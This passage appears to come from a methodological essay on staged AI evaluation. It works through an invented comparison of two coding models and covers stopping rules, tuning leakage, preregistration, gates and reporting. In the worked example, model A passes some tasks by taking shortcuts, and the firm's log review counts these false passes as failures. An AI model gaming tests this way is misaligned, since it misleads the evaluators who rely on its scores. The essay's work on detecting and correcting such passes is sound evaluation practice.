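I think the best argument for stages is a more modest one, that a cheap early run can catch problems before an expensive later one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs on part of the data, then alternating between small debugging runs and larger ones until the setup works. An evaluator who does this finds the missing program before running 10,000 attempts without it. The order of the four questions is then mainly the order for drawing conclusions. The evaluator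 can collect data for several of them together, but should compute margins at every step and must be willing to go back.

### A worked example

This example is invented. The software firm is choosing between two new models, again called A and B but unrelated to the earlier pair. It has 200 new repair tasks and has tuned its prompts on other tasks. In a plan written before the first run, the firm sets two token budgets, commits to counting false passes as failures, and states that a gap of less than 3 points wouldn't affect its choice.

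| Step | Tasks | A passes | B passes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, small budget | 200 | 140 (70.0%) | 128 (64.0%) | A by 6.0 points |
| After log review | 190 | 128 (67.4%) | 126 (66.3%) | A by 1.1 points |
| Large budget, after the same review | 190 | 130 (68.4%) | 141 (74.2%) | B by 5.8 points |

In the first run, A leads by 12 tasks. Suppose A alone passes 33 tasks and B alone passes 21. A paired comparison then gives a range of −1.2 to 13.2 points for A's lead on similar tasks. The firm therefore knows on the first day that the lead could be due to chance, so it keeps both models in the test.

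Next the firm reviews the logs of both passes and failures. Model A took a shortcut on 12 of its passes and model B on 2. Without those passes, A's lead falls from 12 tasks to 2. Ten tasks that both models failed turn out to be broken, so the firm drops them for both.

The corrected figures depend on the rule for scoring false passes, and only a rerun with the loophole closed would show the true ones. If A could have done all 12 of its falsely passed tasks without the loophole and B neither of its two, A would lead by 14 tasks, or 7.4 points. If A could have done none of its 12 and B both of its two, the models would be level.

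The logs also show that B often ran out of tokens and A rarely did. The plan already included the larger token budget, so the firm runs both models with it on the 190 sound tasks and reviews the logs in the same way. A solves two more tasks than before and B solves 15 more, which puts B ahead by 11.

Of the 190 tasks, both models solve 110, A alone solves 20, B alone solves 31, and neither solves 29. B's lead is 11/190, or 5.8 percentage points. The variance of the difference on a single task is 51/190 − (11/190)², or about 0.265. This gives a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 13.1 points.

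So the firm hasn't shown that B is better, or that the larger budget changes the ranking. The gap moved by 13 tasks (6.8 points) in B's favour, but a change between two gaps is noisier than either gap, and its margin of error could be as wide as 10 points.

The firm may still have enough data to decide. At the budget its staff will use, the interval allows A a lead of at most 1.5 points, and the firm had planned to treat a gap under 3 points as unimportant. If B costs the same or less, the firm can buy it without knowing whether it is better. It needs more data only if B costs more, because it would then have to know whether B is better by enough to justify the higher price.

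In that case, the firm would need about 620 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.8 points. If the measured gap is partly luck and the true gap is 4 points, it would need about 1,300 tasks for the same chance.

An evaluator who stopped at the first row would have bought A. One who stopped at the second would have called it a tie and perhaps bought the cheaper model, and one who looked only at the last row would have declared B the winner. The firm made 400 attempts with the small budget and 380 with the large one, only 20 fewer than the 800 it would have needed to run everything at once. The main benefit of staging was that if the first logs had revealed a missing program, the firm would have wasted the 400 small-budget attempts and none of the large-budget ones.

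### Adding tasks until the answer is clear

Suppose the firm stops at 190 tasks if the interval excludes zero, and otherwise continues to 620 and checks again. A false winner could then appear by chance at either check. If the models were equally good, the firm would declare a winner about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and more checks would raise the rate further. *CELEUS* (2026) makes this criticism of many methods for cheaper evaluation, whose intervals may fail when the evaluator checks them repeatedly and uses the data to decide when to stop.

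One solution is an "anytime-valid" interval, which is wide enough to stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. Another is to check the results at a few planned points and use stricter thresholds at each, as medical trials do. The firm could also treat the first 190 tasks as a pilot and base its conclusion on 620 new ones, which is simple but wasteful.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) suggests stopping when the estimate is precise enough, rather than when one side is ahead. This suits evaluators who can't plan a sample size because they don't know how big the gap is or how noisy the results will be. The method can fail if the model changes during the test. It also assumes that the items come in random order, so the firm should shuffle its tasks rather than start with the easy ones.

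Stopping early saves the most when the answer is obvious. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, notes that the savings depend on difficulty, and comparing two nearly equal models is about the hardest case. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies from run to run, which makes results harder to reproduce. An evaluator who stops early should publish the stopping rule with the score.

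### Tuning on the items that produce the score

In a staged evaluation, people fix errors by looking at the results and changing the setup. The final setup may therefore suit these items better than others.

Suppose the firm tries ten equally good prompts, each with a true score of 70%, on 100 tasks with one trial each. If the trials vary by chance as much as in the earlier 200-item example, the best of the ten will typically score about 74%, but its expected score on new tasks is still 70%. By reporting the 74%, the firm overstates the prompt's performance without meaning to mislead anyone.

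Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They distinguish which prompt looked best from how well the whole procedure, including tuning, will do on new tasks, which is nearly always what a buyer wants to know. Their method freezes a shortlist of candidates after tuning, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted mix. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, reporting the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The method's guarantee is conditional on that shortlist and covers the weighted mix instead of the single prompt that a firm would actually use.

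A simpler protection is to keep separate sets of items. The Network calls the failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2–5 items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, for the final score only

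The Network describes these proportions as a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small tests. If the firm split its 200 tasks this way, it would have about 45 left for the final comparison. With the variance in the worked example, the smallest gap that 45 tasks can reliably detect is about 21 points, compared with about 10 points for all 190. If the firm is only choosing among a few prompts, it could tune on 50 tasks and report on 145, which would lower the smallest detectable gap to about 12 points. The Network points out that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its share of the tasks.

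The firm should also keep related tasks in the same set. If three of five tasks from the same program are in the tuning set and the other two are in the evaluation set, the evaluation set is not really new.

### Dropping models and choosing tests along the way

Evaluators who work in stages are also tempted to keep only the models that did well in the first round. If the firm had dropped B after the first run, it would never have learned that B makes better use of a larger budget. The early ranking came from the small budget and included A's shortcuts. Dropping models is still sensible when there are many candidates, and some of the methods in *Are We Testing Too Much?* do this. But evaluators should drop a model only if the interval around its gap to the leader excludes any gap small enough to close, and if they have no reason to expect the later conditions to favour it.

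A related mistake is to choose the perturbations after reading the errors. If an evaluator sees that A often fails on long programs and adds a test with even longer ones, A will look fragile. This helps to find causes, but it is a bad way to compare models, because B got no test aimed at its own weaknesses. In the worked example, the firm had listed both token budgets beforehand. If it had added the larger one only after noticing that B kept running out of tokens, B's 5.8-point lead would be a hypothesis to test on new tasks.

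Researchers can have many such choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, the models seemed to show strong human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three models that agreed with one another and present them as a robustness check.

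### Writing the plan down first

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Researchers use Vaccaro's template to record the exact model version, full prompts, token and retry limits, rules for excluding answers, and every variant they will test. They then have to report the results for all the variants, including the disappointing ones. They also record how many prompts and models they tried during development, since a registered prompt may be the best of fifteen that they tried.

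A researcher can still evaluate in stages, as long as they register the rules for moving between stages before the pilot. One such rule could be to switch to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

Horton and colleagues object that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because nothing else stops people from trying versions until one works. I find this convincing for cheap experiments. It also answers the objection that researchers can simply publish their code, since published code lets others repeat the final run but doesn't show the runs before it. Dishonesty is a harder problem, because someone can explore in private and then register the version that worked. A disclosure form makes this riskier but doesn't prevent it.

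Vaccaro, writing about behavioural experiments, thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for such choices because their items and scoring are fixed. That was fair when a benchmark was a list of questions, but an evaluator of agents now also chooses the harness, the budget, the effort level and how to treat cheating. Any of these can change a score by more than the gap between two models.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, go further and aim to make private exploration useless. The researcher registers the experiment together with a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs it on the first eligible model released. They tested this on two tasks in which the true effect was zero. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, a configuration that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9%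 of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a test they preregistered themselves, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to do so on the next.

Some of those failures probably occurred because the original results were lucky. On one task, the threshold for a false effect was 53 answers out of 100 when the true figure was about 50, and a model guessing at random would reach it about 31% of the time. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well deliberate tuning carries over. This hardly matters for the protocol, which should catch lucky results too. The firm can't use the protocol to choose between A and B, because they already exist, but it could use it to check a general claim, such as that its harness gets better performance from models than a rival harness does.

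Robustness tests can follow the same principle on a smaller scale. *RadOnc-Agent* (2026) tested an AI system for radiotherapy departments on 200 scenarios. The developers chose in advance a subset of 90 runs to disrupt, half with a missing input and half with a temporary software failure. They locked the system's prompt and interfaces before they finished building the scenarios, and used none of the scenarios to improve the system.

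A good report shows how its plans changed. The medical benchmark *IatroBench* (2026), which measures harm from omissions in answers, includes a table comparing each registered test with the one its developers ran. For one hypothesis, they had registered that they would exclude empty answers but then scored them as harmful. The table also gives the result under the registered version, in which five of the six models meet the criterion and GPT-5.2 does not.

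The wording also matters. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, calls one set of tests "pre-specified" rather than "preregistered". The plan and the results first appear in the same saved version of the project's files, so readers have only the researcher's word that the plan came first.

### Frozen predictions in EvalRx

Preregistration is harder for attribution, because an evaluator can't predict the causes of errors before seeing any. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that avoids this problem by splitting the cases. The agents look for patterns of failure in an exploration set, then must turn each suspicion into a falsifiable prediction and freeze it before the test. Each prediction specifies the suspected mechanism, the cases it applies to, the direction and minimum size of the effect, and the statistical test.

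The verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive". A prediction is supported only if the effect goes in the predicted direction, is large enough and still holds after a correction for the number of things tested. The system then searches for a repair, such as a new prompt or an extra checking step. It freezes the best candidate and compares it with the unchanged model on a sealed set of cases. The candidate becomes the new version only if it helps the target cases without doing too much damage elsewhere.

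In one case, Google's small model Gemma-4-E2B was misreading charts. The agents took 26 measurements and passed on nine signals for screening, one of which survived the correction. The repair made the model copy out the chart and zoom in on details before answering. On the sealed cases, it raised accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%, fixing 45 answers and breaking six.

In a second case, on audio questions, a repair raised accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. It fixed 30 answers and broke eight, a far larger gain than luck would explain, but none of the proposed causes passed its test. EvalRx's formal rule promotes a repair only if its diagnosis is supported, so it would have blocked a repair that works. Liu and colleagues report the repair separately as a measured improvement with an unknown cause. That seems right, because a firm that wants working software can use the repair today, while a researcher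 who wants to understand the model still has to find the cause.

The evidence is stronger for the repairs than for the diagnoses. EvalRx can use a third set of cases to test the frozen predictions, but Liu and colleagues left it out of their experiments because their sets were so small that the test would often have missed real effects. The agents therefore tested their predictions on the same cases they had used to form them. Freezing a prediction stops anyone from changing it afterwards, but a pattern that arose by chance in those cases will still be there when the prediction is tested on them. The models were also small or old (those of known size had at most 30 billion parameters), so the gains may not carry over to frontier models.

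### Gates

A gate is a condition that a result must meet before the evaluation moves to the next stage. Gates save money when a system is clearly bad, but each additional gate can also reject sound systems. If a sound system passes each of four independent gates with probability 0.9, it passes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about a third of sound systems would fail. To let 90% of them through, each gate would have to pass a sound system about 97.4% of the time. Fewer sound systems fail if the gates tend to agree with one another, but at least 10% still fail if each gate rejects one in ten.

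The same arithmetic has worse consequences when the evaluator is looking for danger. Suppose a laboratory runs its expensive, thorough test only on models that all four of its cheap screens flag for a dangerous skill, and each screen independently flags a dangerous model with probability 0.9. About a third of dangerous models would then never reach the thorough test. The laboratory should instead send on any model that at least one screen flags. If each screen flags 5% of harmless models, about 19% of harmless models would also get the thorough test, which is worth the expense.

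A gate can also turn a near miss into a failure. Cochinescu built software that makes a small chatbot express doubt and admit mistakes, and set seven checks for it before testing. It failed four of them. One required a difference of at least 0.03, and the measured difference was 0.029. In a later run of the same comparison it was 0.023, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.048, so it is unclear whether the true difference met the margin, and "inconclusive" would have been more accurate than "failed".

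Another of the failed checks, meant to test whether the chatbot's expressed confidence matched its accuracy, was itself faulty. A version that stated every answer confidently got a nearly perfect mark, because about 90% of its answers happened to be right and the check counted confident statements as 90% certain. Cochinescu added a better check, labelled it as a later addition, left the original failures in place and reported that the new check failed too. This is a reasonable example for anyone who finds a bad gate halfway through. A trial run on a case with a known answer can catch some bad gates earlier, but not all. Cochinescu had done one with a simulated model, and all five checks passed.

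Strict gates make most sense for checking that the test itself works. If the logs are incomplete, a tool is missing or the grader disagrees with people, the evaluator should stop, fix the fault and run the test again, because results from later stages can't be trusted until then. Strict gates also suit failures that must not recur. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying known failures with strict thresholds before releasing an agent, and using statistical bounds for the rarer risks that come up in simulation. For performance comparisons, it is usually better to report the interval and let readers decide than to set a pass mark.

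### What the final report should contain

The Network's members have also written about reporting, under their abbreviated name. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks for the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. A staged evaluation has to add its own history, because the reader can't otherwise tell which results came from the plan and which from a hunch along the way. The firm's report on A and B should therefore contain:

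- the decision it informs, and the smallest gap that would matter
- the model versions, provider, harness, tools, budgets and effort settings
- where the tasks came from, how the firm split them, and what it tuned on
- the raw and corrected scores, with the details of each correction
- every condition in the plan, with its result, and any condition added later, marked as such
- the interval for each comparison, what it covers, and any rule for stopping or adding tasks
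- the doubts that have no number, such as whether small repair tasks resemble the firm's own code
- every departure from the plan, and the reason for it

The conclusion can be short. With the large budget, B solved 5.8 percentage points more of the firm's tasks than A, with an interval from −1.5 to 13.1. Most of A's early lead came from shortcuts. The firm has not shown that B is better, but any advantage for A is probably too small to matter.

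The AAIMES Network advises withholding dangerous test content, attack methods that would help criminals, and enough of the test items to keep them out of future training data. It suggests giving more detail to governments and developers than to the public. Readers who get less detail should still learn how the evaluator built and checked the test.

Current practice is a long way from this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 practitioners to design a format for reporting an evaluation's design, preparation, run, maintenance and publication. They applied an automated version to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so there was no independent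 result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported results, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

The audit is based on structured records, so it probably counts some settings as missing that developers published in long documents. It also doesn't cover most of what a staged evaluation needs to disclose. Reuel and colleagues include pilot runs, early commitments and changes made during the run in their framework, but they leave them out of the automatic cards because there is rarely a public record of such decisions. They expect evaluators to record these decisions in a preregistration and link to it.
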